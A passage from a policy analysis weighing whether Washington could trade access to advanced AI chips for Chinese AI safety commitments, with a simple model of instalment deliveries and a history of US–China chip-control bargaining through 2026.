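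Mallaby wants both governments to review models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and to stop developers from publishing the weights of powerful ones. He expects other countries to follow, because none of them can build the whole technology alone. He compares this with the nuclear non-proliferation bargain, in which countries could have civilian nuclear power if they did not build a bomb. Similarly, countries would receive AI if they kept dangerous models closed.

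Mallaby would not give up the controls in advance, but he thinks loosening them would be "a trade worth considering" if it were the "sweetener" that secured an agreement. The Wire China's interviewer asked why China would need a sweetener, since fear of attacks on its own networks might lead it to close its strongest models anyway. Mallaby replied that Beijing could restrict a dangerous model at home and still let companies publish it abroad, where it would mostly disrupt Western systems.

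If the controls barely slow China, as he believes, lifting them would do the United States little harm but would also give China little reason to make concessions. McGuire thinks the controls will hurt China more each year, and told Mallaby that by 2027 or 2028 it might lack the domestic computing power to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. If he is right, China would concede a great deal for chips, but the United States would give up a large advantage by supplying them. A bargain needs chips that would benefit China more than they would harm the United States. Chips for serving ordinary customers might qualify, if Washington could be confident that China used them for nothing else.

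### Triolo's narrower claim

Paul Triolo criticises the controls but does not propose a sale. In a reply quoted by Domino Theory, he objects that Anthropic's memo, which argued for tighter controls alongside safety talks, does not explain how deeper work on safety would survive the diplomatic damage. He writes that a strategy of publicly blaming Chinese progress on "illicit extraction, loopholes, and authoritarian ambition" makes technical dialogue harder.

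This claim is easier to accept than Mallaby's, because it concerns the effect of tightening controls and does not assume that China would keep a bargain. It is also partly about tone, and Washington could stop describing Chinese engineers as thieves while keeping every existing control.

Triolo had gone further in 2025, arguing in The Cairo Review that American policy had blocked progress towards an international safety regime, since no rules could work worldwide without China. "Blocked" seems too strong, given his own account of a meeting he attended in Paris in February 2025, more than two years after the first controls, at which China presented its new network of AI safety institutions. Chinese researchers were evidently still willing to discuss safety with foreigners, whatever effect the controls had had on official talks.

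### What each side would hand over

Mallaby does not say which chips he would release or how many. The H200 would make a poor offer, because Washington approved limited sales of it in January 2026 without asking for safety commitments. A better offer would be a more advanced chip such as Nvidia's B30A, which the United States had not agreed to release as of May.

The quota should count total processing power, because a quota that counted chips would allow more computing power with each new generation. McGuire told Mallaby that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as good as Huawei's and, according to Huawei's own plans, would be 17 times as good in two years. Even a quota that looked small to Nvidia could be large relative to China's supply. McGuire estimated that H200 sales alone might add as much computing power as China could make in a year. Quarterly deliveries that each equalled a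 tenth of China's annual output would add 40 percent to that output over a year.

BIS could issue a separate licence for each delivery, naming the buyer, the data centre and the permitted use. It would approve the next licence only if China had kept its promises. BIS could also require the exporter to check that the chips stayed where the licence said. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify the location of AI chips, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

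In return, China might accept some or all of these commitments:

| Commitment | What China would promise | What it might cost China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | To test frontier models for help with cyberattacks and weapons before release, and share the results | Delays, and some risk to trade secrets |
| Release | To keep private the weights of any model that passes an agreed danger threshold | Foreign users who choose Chinese models because they can download them |
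| Incident reports | To tell Washington within a fixed time if a model escapes or attacks outside systems | Embarrassment, and sometimes the exposure of a weakness |

Washington should not offer the same chip access for every safety commitment. China has already agreed to an incident channel without getting chips, and Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, told Yuyuan Tantian that the channel and the prevention of misuse both serve China's interests. Testing may not be very difficult for China either, since MacCarthy thinks the country could easily adapt its existing reviews of AI content to cover safety.

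Limits on releasing models would demand the most of China and bring the largest benefit to foreigners. MacCarthy wrote in July that China was moving towards closing its most capable models, and the head of one Chinese company told Mallaby that he was unsure how long his company's models could stay open. If Beijing closed them for its own reasons, Washington would gain nothing by offering chip access in return for limits on release. But in October China's commerce ministry promised automatic export licences for new open-source releases, so Beijing had not decided to close them.

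### Chips stay, promises may not

An immediate exchange would be risky for Washington, because it could not take the chips back and China would lose nothing under the agreement if it broke its commitments. McGuire expects that even a halt to further sales would take a few years to have an effect, since China could keep using the chips it had.

Washington could offer rented compute instead. McGuire told Mallaby that this was attractive because if Chinese developers did all their work on American cloud services, the United States could shut them off at any time. Mallaby asked how it would do that without knowing which accounts were Chinese. An agreement could solve this by requiring Chinese customers to identify themselves in return for legal access to better machines.

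Beijing would have good reason to hesitate after Lutnick's June order, which led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. MacCarthy calls this government power a "kill switch" and expects it to make other countries reluctant to depend on American AI. A Chinese company that trained its models on rented American machines would face the same risk of being cut off. Chips in its own data centre would be safer for the company, but Washington could no longer withdraw them.

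### Delivery in instalments

Instalments are a compromise. China keeps each delivery, but it can lose the next one. A simple model shows how much this would help.

Suppose the United States delivers chips at the start of every six-month period. Each delivery is worth b to China, and China loses c per period by keeping its safety promise. China values a benefit in the next period at δ times the same benefit now, so if δ = 0.9, a gain of 10 next period is worth 9 today. If China breaks its promise, the United States detects the breach with probability q in each period and ends deliveries permanently once it does.

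If China always complies, it gains b − c in every period. The total value of that stream is:

(b − c) / (1 − δ)

If China always cheats, it saves c and receives the full b, but only until Washington catches it. The chance of reaching the next delivery is 1 − q, so cheating is worth:

b / (1 − δ + δq)

Compliance pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Rearranging gives the highest cost that China would bear:

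c ≤ bδq / (1 − δ + δq)

With b = 10 and δ = 0.9, the results are:

| Chance of detection per period (q) | Average number of deliveries a cheat would receive | Highest cost China would bear (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 5 | About 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 20 | About 3.1 |

Even if detection were certain, China would not accept a cost of 10, because if it cheated it would keep the delivery it had already received and lose only future ones. If the United States delivered everything at the start, China would accept no cost at all, however good the detection, because there would be no deliveries left to stop.

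The United States would not have to catch every breach. If China had to give up 5 per period to keep a promise, half the value of the chips, the promise would hold if the United States had about an 11 percent chance of catching a breach in each period. If China had to give up 8, the chance would have to be about 44 percent. Instalments therefore work well for promises that require little sacrifice or are easy to check, but badly for a promise that requires a large sacrifice and is easy to break in secret, such as a limit on what companies train in private.

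### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the United States always delivers on time, but the Trump administration blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. Suppose China expected a one-in-three chance each period that Washington would stop deliveries for reasons of its own. China would then value future deliveries less, in effect lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.6. At q = 0.2, the highest cost China would bear would drop from about 6.4 to 2.3, so unreliable American policy would make Chinese cheating more likely.

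False accusations would have a similar effect. If Washington wrongly accused an honest China 5 percent of the time and ended deliveries, the limit at q = 0.2 would fall to about 4.8. The threat to end deliveries for good is also doubtful, because Nvidia would want its customers back and a later president might let it resume sales. If China expected only a short pause, the threat would do less to deter it from cheating.

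Both b and c would change over time. The chips would be worth less to China as China's own chips improved or smuggling became easier. Compliance could suddenly require China to give up much more if a Chinese laboratory were about to make a discovery that the agreement forbade it to pursue. China might comply for years while it gave up little by doing so, collect every delivery, and then break the agreement when it mattered most.

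The formula's largest omission is the military value of the chips. It shows when China would comply, but not whether the United States should want the deal. China's armed forces could benefit from the computing power even if Beijing kept every safety promise. If China cheated and the chance of detection was 0.2, it would receive and keep five deliveries on average, so Washington would have to judge before the first delivery whether it could accept that outcome.

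### What inspectors could check

How well an exchange worked would depend heavily on q, which differs from one promise to another. A breach of the limits on releasing model weights would be obvious, although Chinese officials could call it an unauthorised leak. The agreement could address this by suspending chip deliveries after any publication of weights, whatever the excuse, which would give Beijing a reason to make companies guard them.

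Promises about deployed models can be partly checked. American testers can prompt a publicly available model to see whether its safeguards work, as CAISI has done with DeepSeek's models. They cannot test a version that a company uses only internally or supplies to the army. A government could also submit test results from a safer version than the one its companies run.

Training is much harder to monitor. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and measure its electricity use, but they couldn't tell from either figure whether the machines were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A developer could provide better evidence by keeping a complete record of its training run while the chips stored digital fingerprints of the model at random moments. Inspectors could then rerun parts of the training from the record and check whether the results matched the fingerprints.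 They would need close access to valuable secrets, and they would still miss any work done on chips that China had not declared.

Selling American chips to China could help with monitoring, because those chips, unlike Chinese ones, could carry an American device that reported their location or some of their activity. But a chip's location alone doesn't show how it is being used. Counting chips will also become less informative over time. McGuire told Mallaby that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability, and he fears that a small open model on a personal computer could eventually perform the most dangerous tasks.

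Inspectors also need to know what counts as a breach. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, told Mallaby that the nuclear comparison was weak for this reason. A bomb looks quite different from a power station, but the same AI model can serve harmless and harmful purposes. Language adds to the difficulty because, as Yuyuan Tantian noted, Chinese uses one word, 安全, for both "safety" and "security". It also reported that Americans worry more about catastrophe, while Chinese officials worry more about harm from AI in everyday use. Unless the two sides agreed on a danger threshold, China could publish a model that Washington considered forbidden and sincerely deny breaking the agreement.

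Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists verification and access among the concerns that could disrupt the safety talks, but suggests that bureaucratic capacity may be the more immediate constraint. Trading chip access for safety commitments would strain that capacity. Technical staff would have to judge China's compliance every few months, and the Commerce Department would have to base licensing decisions on their findings, probably while Nvidia and members of Congress pressed for opposite decisions.

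### Singer's rejection, and a reply

Singer thinks Washington should reject any chips-for-safety exchange in 2026, as it did in 2024, and he considers a grand bargain "neither realistic nor desirable". He wants talks limited to extreme risks. In Geneva the Chinese side had hoped to get export controls lifted, and an offer of chips could revive that argument. Thorbecke agrees that neither side should trade chip access for promises about "risks that know no borders".

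The best reply is that shared interest does not cover everything Washington wants. It may be enough for incident reports and for tests that protect Chinese banks. It is a much weaker reason for China to accept limits on open models, because Chinese companies would lose customers and foreigners would get much of the protection. Singer's talks could help Chinese officials understand the danger of open models, but they would give Beijing no new reason to accept that loss.

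Washington has already approved large chip sales to China, so refusing to trade chips for safety does not keep the chips out. If the administration intends to allow sales anyway, it could ask for a safety commitment as well as the share of revenue it demanded in 2025.

If Washington waits, it may also get less in return for easing the controls. A Brookings commentary argues that the controls make less sense as Chinese chips improve, and cites GLM-5, an open model from Zhipu that relies entirely on domestic chips and has coding abilities similar to those of its rivals. But the same trend makes China less interested in a deal. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, so Washington might have to offer something considerably better to get even a modest promise.

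The reply is therefore a stronger argument for a small exchange than for the broad pact Mallaby has in mind. The United States could release a limited quantity of better chips every six months, and China could stop its companies from publishing the weights of models that failed an agreed test of whether they can help with biological weapons. Each side could see if the other broke the deal, and neither government wants terrorists to have such a model. China would probably insist on the same rule for American developers. McGuire agrees that powerful open models are dangerous but warns that regulating them in the United States raises constitutional free-speech questions, so Washington might struggle to impose that rule.

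## Can chip controls be kept out of trade bargaining?

Even a small exchange of that kind would mean bargaining over chip controls, which American officials say they do not do. Greer said in September 2026 that the economic talks excluded them, and MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep them out of the safety talks too. Washington has repeatedly used export controls in trade bargaining since April 2025, which casts doubt on Greer's statement. But there is no public sign that it has traded a control for a promise about AI safety, so the separation MacCarthy and Schonander want appears to have held so far.

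American governments historically kept national-security controls out of trade negotiations, especially with China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official quoted there, wrote that China had tried for more than 40 years to make the controls "negotiable and transactional" and had "finally succeeded".

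### Nvidia's H20, April to August 2025

Padilla was writing about the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier American limits. It had much less computing power than the chips Nvidia sold elsewhere, but it worked with Nvidia's software tools, which most of the AI industry uses. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence "for the indefinite future" to sell the chip to China. The government cited security, saying the H20 "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China".

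Nvidia estimated that the restrictions would cut its revenue by $15 billion, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025). Its sales in China were $17 billion in the previous fiscal year, or 13 percent of its total sales.

On 14 July, three months after the H20 control was imposed indefinitely, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences. The next day Bessent called the control "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", where he had met He Lifeng in May and June. Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," meaning the agreement to restart Chinese shipments of rare earths. A week later, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lutnick* (2025), he said the United States had offered to remove the H20 controls if China loosened its restrictions on rare-earth magnets. He also said that where to draw the line on export controls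 would be open to negotiation at the next round, in Stockholm.

American officials therefore stated the link openly, but there are reasons to doubt their account. In June, Bessent had told Congress that the London agreement was not a "quid pro quo". When members asked whether he planned to ease chip controls, he cited the H20 restriction as proof that the administration had "done just the opposite".

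China's commerce ministry also contradicted Lutnick, and its account implies that China owed nothing in return for the H20 chip. In a statement translated in Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025), the ministry said that in early July Washington had lifted the restrictions discussed in London, and had announced only afterwards, on its own initiative, that it would allow H20 exports.

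Each government had a reason to prefer its own version. Members of both parties in Congress were attacking the decision, which was easier for Washington to defend as a trade than as a unilateral concession. Beijing considers the controls illegitimate and would not want to admit that it had exchanged minerals for access to Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

Nvidia may also have influenced the decision more than China did. Jensen Huang, then the company's chief executive, had met Trump a few days earlier and had been arguing that Nvidia could lose its leading position to Huawei if it could not sell to Chinese developers. Bessent argued similarly on 15 July that the United States could sell the H20 if Huawei already had an equivalent. That reasoning does not depend on any Chinese concession. The administration may have wanted to lift the control for commercial reasons and then counted this as part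 of the trade deal. But even if China never accepted H20 sales as a concession, American negotiators say they offered them as one, so the control was open to negotiation.

In August the administration added its demand for 15 percent of the revenue from these sales. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that they saw this as a one-off product of the trade negotiations. The money was to come from Nvidia and AMD, so China gave nothing in return. Just Security points out that the US constitution bans taxes on exports and that the 2018 export control law forbids charging fees for processing licences. The payment also did nothing to reduce the risk the government had cited in April, that the chips could be used in a supercomputer.

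### The subsidiaries rule and rare earths, autumn 2025

The clearest exchange came a few months later. A company on the Entity List could get around its licence requirements by buying through a subsidiary that was not on the list. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department closed this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the requirements to any entity at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed entities (International Trade Insights, 2025). If two listed companies each held 30 percent of a chip designer, for example, the designer would face the same licence requirements as its owners.

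On 9 October China announced controls on rare earths that also applied outside its borders, and added 14 companies to its "unreliable entity" blacklist. According to Just Security, this was probably partly a response to the American rule. Trump threatened his 100 percent tariff the next day.

Trump and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea, and on 1 November the White House published the terms of the trade truce. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. "In exchange", according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025), China suspended the October controls. It also agreed to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. The firm says this effectively removed some controls from 2023, so China's concessions went beyond the October controls.

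The link is explicit in this case because the US government committed to suspending the Affiliates Rule as part of the deal. Each side eased an export control in exchange for the other doing the same. Whether Washington gained depends on how much it had needed the rule. If the rule closed a serious gap, the truce reopened it for at least a year.

The regulation shows how easily a government can use a control in this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) wrote the end of the suspension into the regulation itself, through amendments due to take effect on 10 November 2026. The Affiliates Rule would therefore return automatically unless someone acted, which put pressure on China to renew the deal.

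Shortly before the deadline, the bureau postponed the rule's return until 10 January 2027. The suspension was half of a bargain with China, but the notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), does not mention China or rare earths and gives no reason for the new date. It cites a section of the 2018 law that lets the bureau make such changes without advance notice or public comment.

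### What the truce covers now

The truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*), but one Chinese suspension runs a little longer. Beijing announced its main extensions on 9 November, three days after the two sides held a video call on trade. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) lists them, and *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (Global Times, 2026) covers a further announcement on 24 November.

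| Suspended measure | Suspended by | Length of the latest extension |
|---|---|---|
| Licence requirements for subsidiaries of listed companies | United States | To 10 January 2027 |
| Measures against China's maritime industry | United States | Extended in November 2026 |
| Additional tariffs and special port fees | China | Two months from 10 November |
| Export controls on 16 American entities, and measures against 11 others on the "unreliable entity" list | China | Two months from 10 November |
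| General ban on exports to the US of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and stricter checks on graphite | China | To 27 January 2027 |

The truce also pauses China's October 2025 rare-earth controls. Some of these suspensions are only partial. Exporters must still apply for licences to sell dual-use items to the 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). China's ban on selling such items to American military users remains in force.

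The list does not include the American limits on AI chips or chipmaking machines, so Greer's statement in September that chip controls were excluded from the Manhattan round of economic talks was accurate, but narrower than it sounded. Xinhua reports that China's November extension carried out the consensus of that round, the eighth. The American half of the extension kept the Affiliates Rule suspended, and that rule determines which Chinese companies can buy American technology, including chips. The negotiators therefore bargained over which companies the chip limits apply to, although they left the limits themselves unchanged.

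### The H200, January to November 2026

The H200 is a stronger chip than the H20. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell the H200 to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would normally refuse. From 15 January they considered each application on its merits. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists some of the conditions: the exporter had to certify that the United States had enough supply, an American third party had to test the chips, and safeguards had to cover who the customers were and who could use the chips remotely.

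These conditions concern the chips and their users. The safeguards on customers might keep an H200 out of a military laboratory, but they would not make a civilian developer test its models before release. The United States also put a 25 percent tariff on the chips, according to an expert comment from Chatham House, a British think tank. Washington took a share of the money, as it did with the H20. Neither government has named anything China conceded in return.

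Any link to the trade talks is therefore inferred from timing. The new policy came about two and a half months after the truce, and news that about 10 Chinese companies had clearance to buy came during Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The timing is weak evidence because the two governments were holding trade talks or summits for much of the year, so almost any decision would have fallen near one. Bessent also said he knew nothing about the May approvals.

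Few sales seem to have followed. Bessent acknowledged in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, even though he thought China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, reports that Nvidia's $130 billion revenue forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China. The forecast may simply be cautious, but Nvidia would be unlikely to leave out a large and dependable market.

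This can be consistent with the House committee's finding that Washington had approved the sale of almost 900,000 AI chips to Chinese buyers in six months, because a licence allows a sale but does not oblige the company holding it to buy.

China will not concede much in return for permission it barely uses. Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence, because Trump had taken a "very firm line". To win a substantial concession, Washington would probably have to offer a more advanced chip or easier access to rented compute. But ten months after it allowed the H200, it had made rented compute harder to get.

 

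### The remote-access rule of 16 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

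The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. A Malaysian data centre would need a licence to rent 1,000 H200s to a Chinese AI developer, but not to rent out 500. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the computing power of linked sites. Two networked sites that each rented out 500 would therefore need a licence.

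The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file reports.

The rule's official text makes it effective on publication, which was 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, although ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that it took effect immediately. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after publication, to obtain a licence.

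China gave nothing in return for the rule and objected to it. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and said it ran counter to what the two sides had agreed. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington "insist[s] on going its own way", in a statement carried in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Yet a week later the ministry extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban. The extension was for two months, while the previous suspension had lasted a year, so the ministry kept the option of retaliating soon.

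The two governments evidently disagree about whether the truce covers chip controls. Beijing treats a new control as a breach of the leaders' understanding, while Washington considers chips a separate matter. While they disagree, the United States cannot keep the controls out of trade bargaining just by declining to discuss them.

### Was the rule a bargaining move?

Domestic pressure explains the November date better than trade bargaining does. The timing still invites suspicion, because in June 2025 Washington had imposed controls shortly before trade talks and lifted them soon afterwards. But Huang had resigned from Nvidia on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy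 response to the affair, but The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was already completing it.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the remote-access rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Bessent's department, which leads both the trade talks and the AI talks, had therefore also written a chip control.

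That makes separation harder to maintain, although in this case the trade negotiator's department tightened a control just before a summit instead of trading it away. The rule also leaves room for a later bargain because BIS will review applications case by case. The administration could ease the pressure on China by approving more of them, without changing the regulation.

### Controls that a government holds back

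A government can also bargain by holding back new controls. Just Security cites reports that the administration froze new export controls before the 2025 Stockholm talks to avoid disrupting the negotiations. BIS added no entities to the Entity List for nine months after the two countries negotiated a truce in October 2025. An agreement doesn't need to mention this kind of restraint, and outsiders can rarely prove the reason for it.

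After Bessent complained that the Commerce Department was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, Trump suggested on 16 November that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added, "I understand both sides of it." That evening the Commerce and Justice departments gave a different account, saying that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025. Trump's remark shows that he regards good relations with Beijing as an understandable reason to delay a chip control, but it doesn't prove that Lutnick delayed this one.

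### What allies make of it

The United States needs other countries to restrict their own companies, above all the Netherlands and Japan, whose firms make essential chipmaking machines. Padilla asked why allies should accept tougher limits on those exports when Washington "is prepared to trade them away". If a Dutch minister blocks a sale at American request, the Dutch company loses the revenue and perhaps the customer. If Washington then lifts a comparable control in return for rare earths, the United States gets the minerals partly at Dutch expense.

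Washington has not publicly traded away its limits on chipmaking machines, so the minister's fear has not come true in that form. But allies also face quick changes in US policy. The Chatham House comment argues that the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan have found it difficult to plan because of the shifts between Biden's diffusion rule, Trump's relaxation of the H200 limits and the tightening that Congress wants.

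The November rule brings a different grievance, because a Malaysian-owned data centre now needs a licence to import advanced chips, while an American-owned one nearby can import them if its supplier files reports. The Commerce Department can defend the difference by arguing that American owners are easier to supervise, but Malaysian companies may see it as help for their American competitors. Just Security says allies already had a similar suspicion about Biden's controls. The department has also threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, so it is now prepared to use a trade measure to enforce a chip control.

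### Attempts in Congress to limit the president

Members of Congress have objected to this bargaining since the H20 decision. In July 2025, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) urged the Commerce Department to "resume using export controls in the manner envisioned by Congress". Just Security made a milder suggestion, that the administration announce which controls are not negotiable. But an announcement would not bind the administration for long. The H20 control was supposed to last indefinitely, yet the officials who had imposed it on security grounds were soon describing it as a bargaining tool.

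A law would be harder to undo than a regulation. The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. The November rule does much the same, but a later administration could withdraw it, as Trump's did with Biden's rule. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China, requiring the Commerce Department to track chips, and compelling allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. In mid-November The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) reported that China hawks were using the Nvidia affair to push for three bills on technology exports.

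Only some of these proposals would limit bargaining. Reviewing licences would give Congress a say over sales like those of the H200, but it would not have stopped the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, because suspending a rule does not involve granting a licence. Tracking chips would help catch smugglers but leave the president as free as before to make a deal.

Congressional review would also complicate a chips-for-safety exchange. If the United States promised to supply chips in instalments and Congress could block each delivery, the president could not be sure of keeping that promise, and China would have less reason to keep its side of the deal.

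### Has a control ever bought a safety commitment?

The best candidate is the September 2026 package. The same round of talks produced the longer suspension of the Affiliates Rule and the AI dialogue and incident channel, so someone could argue that China accepted the channel partly to secure the suspension. But China matched the American suspension with suspensions of its own, so the trade terms balance without the AI terms. Neither government has said that the channel was given in exchange for anything.

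The Shenzhen meeting is weak evidence that Beijing is not trading safety commitments for looser chip controls. A tighter control took effect on the day of the meeting, yet by Bessent's account Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. If Beijing were making such a trade, it should have withheld that commitment. But the understanding required so little of China that it cannot show what Beijing would want in return for a promise that constrained its companies.

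A real exchange would leave clearer evidence. The best would be an American licence or regulation that made chip access depend on a specific Chinese measure, such as sharing safety test results or keeping certain model weights private. Without that, both governments would have to describe the two steps as linked, because the H20 case showed that one government's statement is weak evidence. If Washington approved a chip more powerful than the H200 in the same week that China announced a new testing rule, the timing would only suggest a link.

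China could also link chip controls to the AI talks by carrying out a threat to cancel a meeting or to refuse to open the incident channel because of the remote-access rule. Three possible occasions fall close together: the Miami meeting in mid-December, the end of the truce on 10 January, and the licence deadline for data centres on 17 February.

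## Do chip controls make China more or less willing to agree on safety?

When China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule, it did not mention the AI dialogue. Global Times reports that the ministry hoped to settle the two countries' differences "through consultation and cooperation". McGuire would expect such a rule to make China more willing to accept limits on its AI in the long run, once it lost hope of catching up. Triolo would expect the rule to harm the safety talks, and Mallaby thinks that looser controls might win a Chinese commitment. MacCarthy and Schonander think that the controls need not affect the talks if both sides leave the controls off the agenda. Bessent says China is talking because the United States is ahead, which implies that protecting the American lead keeps China in the talks.

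Some of these predictions are about China's willingness to talk, and talking requires little of it. McGuire's and Mallaby's predictions are about promises that would hold back Chinese companies, and China has not yet made any such promise to the United States.

### Geneva, 14 May 2024

In November 2023, 13 months after the chip controls took effect, Biden and Xi agreed at their summit in Woodside, California, that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side met for seven hours in Geneva the following May, and that both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent a computer from starting a nuclear war.

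Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. They brought officials from the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls. Yang Tao, a foreign ministry director-general, led the Chinese side. According to the White House (2024), it also included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

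The American delegation raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese foreign ministry, in a summary of the talks translated by Geopolitechs, reported "a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" in AI and called for the United Nations to lead on global rules. Neither government announced an agreement on safety.

### Why no second meeting followed

McGuire writes that the United States sent leading technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He concludes that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology. Singer describes the delegations similarly but concludes only that the two sides had expected different conversations.

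The official lists don't fit well with the strongest version of this story. Four of the six Chinese bodies deal with technology or economic planning, and the two named American leaders held policy posts. But the lists name agencies, not the individuals they sent, so the Chinese officials may still have known little about frontier models.

Ryan Hass of Brookings blames poor preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the meeting "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. If he is right, better preparation could prevent a repeat without any change to the controls.

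Chinese accounts blame American policy. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* cited observers who faulted Washington's "obsession" with competing over AI. Two weeks after the meeting, Sun Chenghao and Zhang Xueyu of Tsinghua University named American technology restrictions as the first obstacle to cooperation and did not expect them to loosen soon. They still recommended regular talks, starting with small projects on shared concerns.

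Observers at the time expected a second round of the Geneva talks. Later in 2024 the United States hosted a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China, Geopolitechs reports. That November Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The newsletter AI Safety in China credits the talks with this statement in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. But negotiators had worked on the statement for more than a year, so the talks can at most have helped it along.

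Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says a second round of the dialogue never reached the agenda after Trump took office in early 2025. Geopolitechs likewise describes the new administration as "relatively cold" towards the dialogue. Neither account says Beijing refused to meet because of chip controls, but neither explains why no second round took place in the Biden administration's last eight months.

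### What had changed by 2026

China agreed to a new dialogue in May 2026 and to an incident channel in September, although Washington still restricted advanced chips. China may have wanted to talk all along. McGuire himself writes that its government had "long sought such a dialogue". According to AI Safety in China, a scholar at a Chinese state academy said at Davos in January 2026 that the official talks should resume, and in Munich in February Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Neither spoke for the government, but both spoke before Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and before the Trump administration first said publicly, on 24 April, that AI would be on the summit agenda.

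Much of the change may therefore have happened in Washington. If so, the return of the talks is weak evidence of how Beijing responds to chip controls. The incident channel is better evidence because it was something new for China to accept.

More dangerous models are a plausible reason for both governments to talk. Mythos could find flaws in software that Chinese banks and power companies also use. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic shared it with a group that grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. China therefore had reason to fear an American capability that its own defenders could not use. This gives some support to McGuire, who expects fear of American models to make China negotiate, but in this case China agreed only to exchange views and warnings. If this danger is driving the talks, they should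 survive a trade quarrel and concentrate on cyberattacks.

Singer emphasises growing Chinese research on extreme risks, such as the Shanghai AI Lab's tests. The concerns that Chinese scholars list publicly have also changed. In 2024 Sun and Zhang described China's worries as information warfare, data leaks and false information. By May 2026 Sun was proposing that the two countries assess terrorist misuse and loss of control over AI agents. The comparison is rough because the earlier list summarised official concerns, while the later one was Sun's own proposal. The next Chinese delegation would be a better test, and Singer's explanation would look much stronger if the delegation included people who run tests like the Shanghai AI Lab's.

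The trade truce probably made an agreement easier, since leaders rarely announce joint projects during a tariff war. But the two governments agreed to the truce in autumn 2025 and then did nothing official on AI for about six months, so the truce cannot be the whole explanation. If it lapses on 10 January, what happens to the AI talks will show how much they depend on it.

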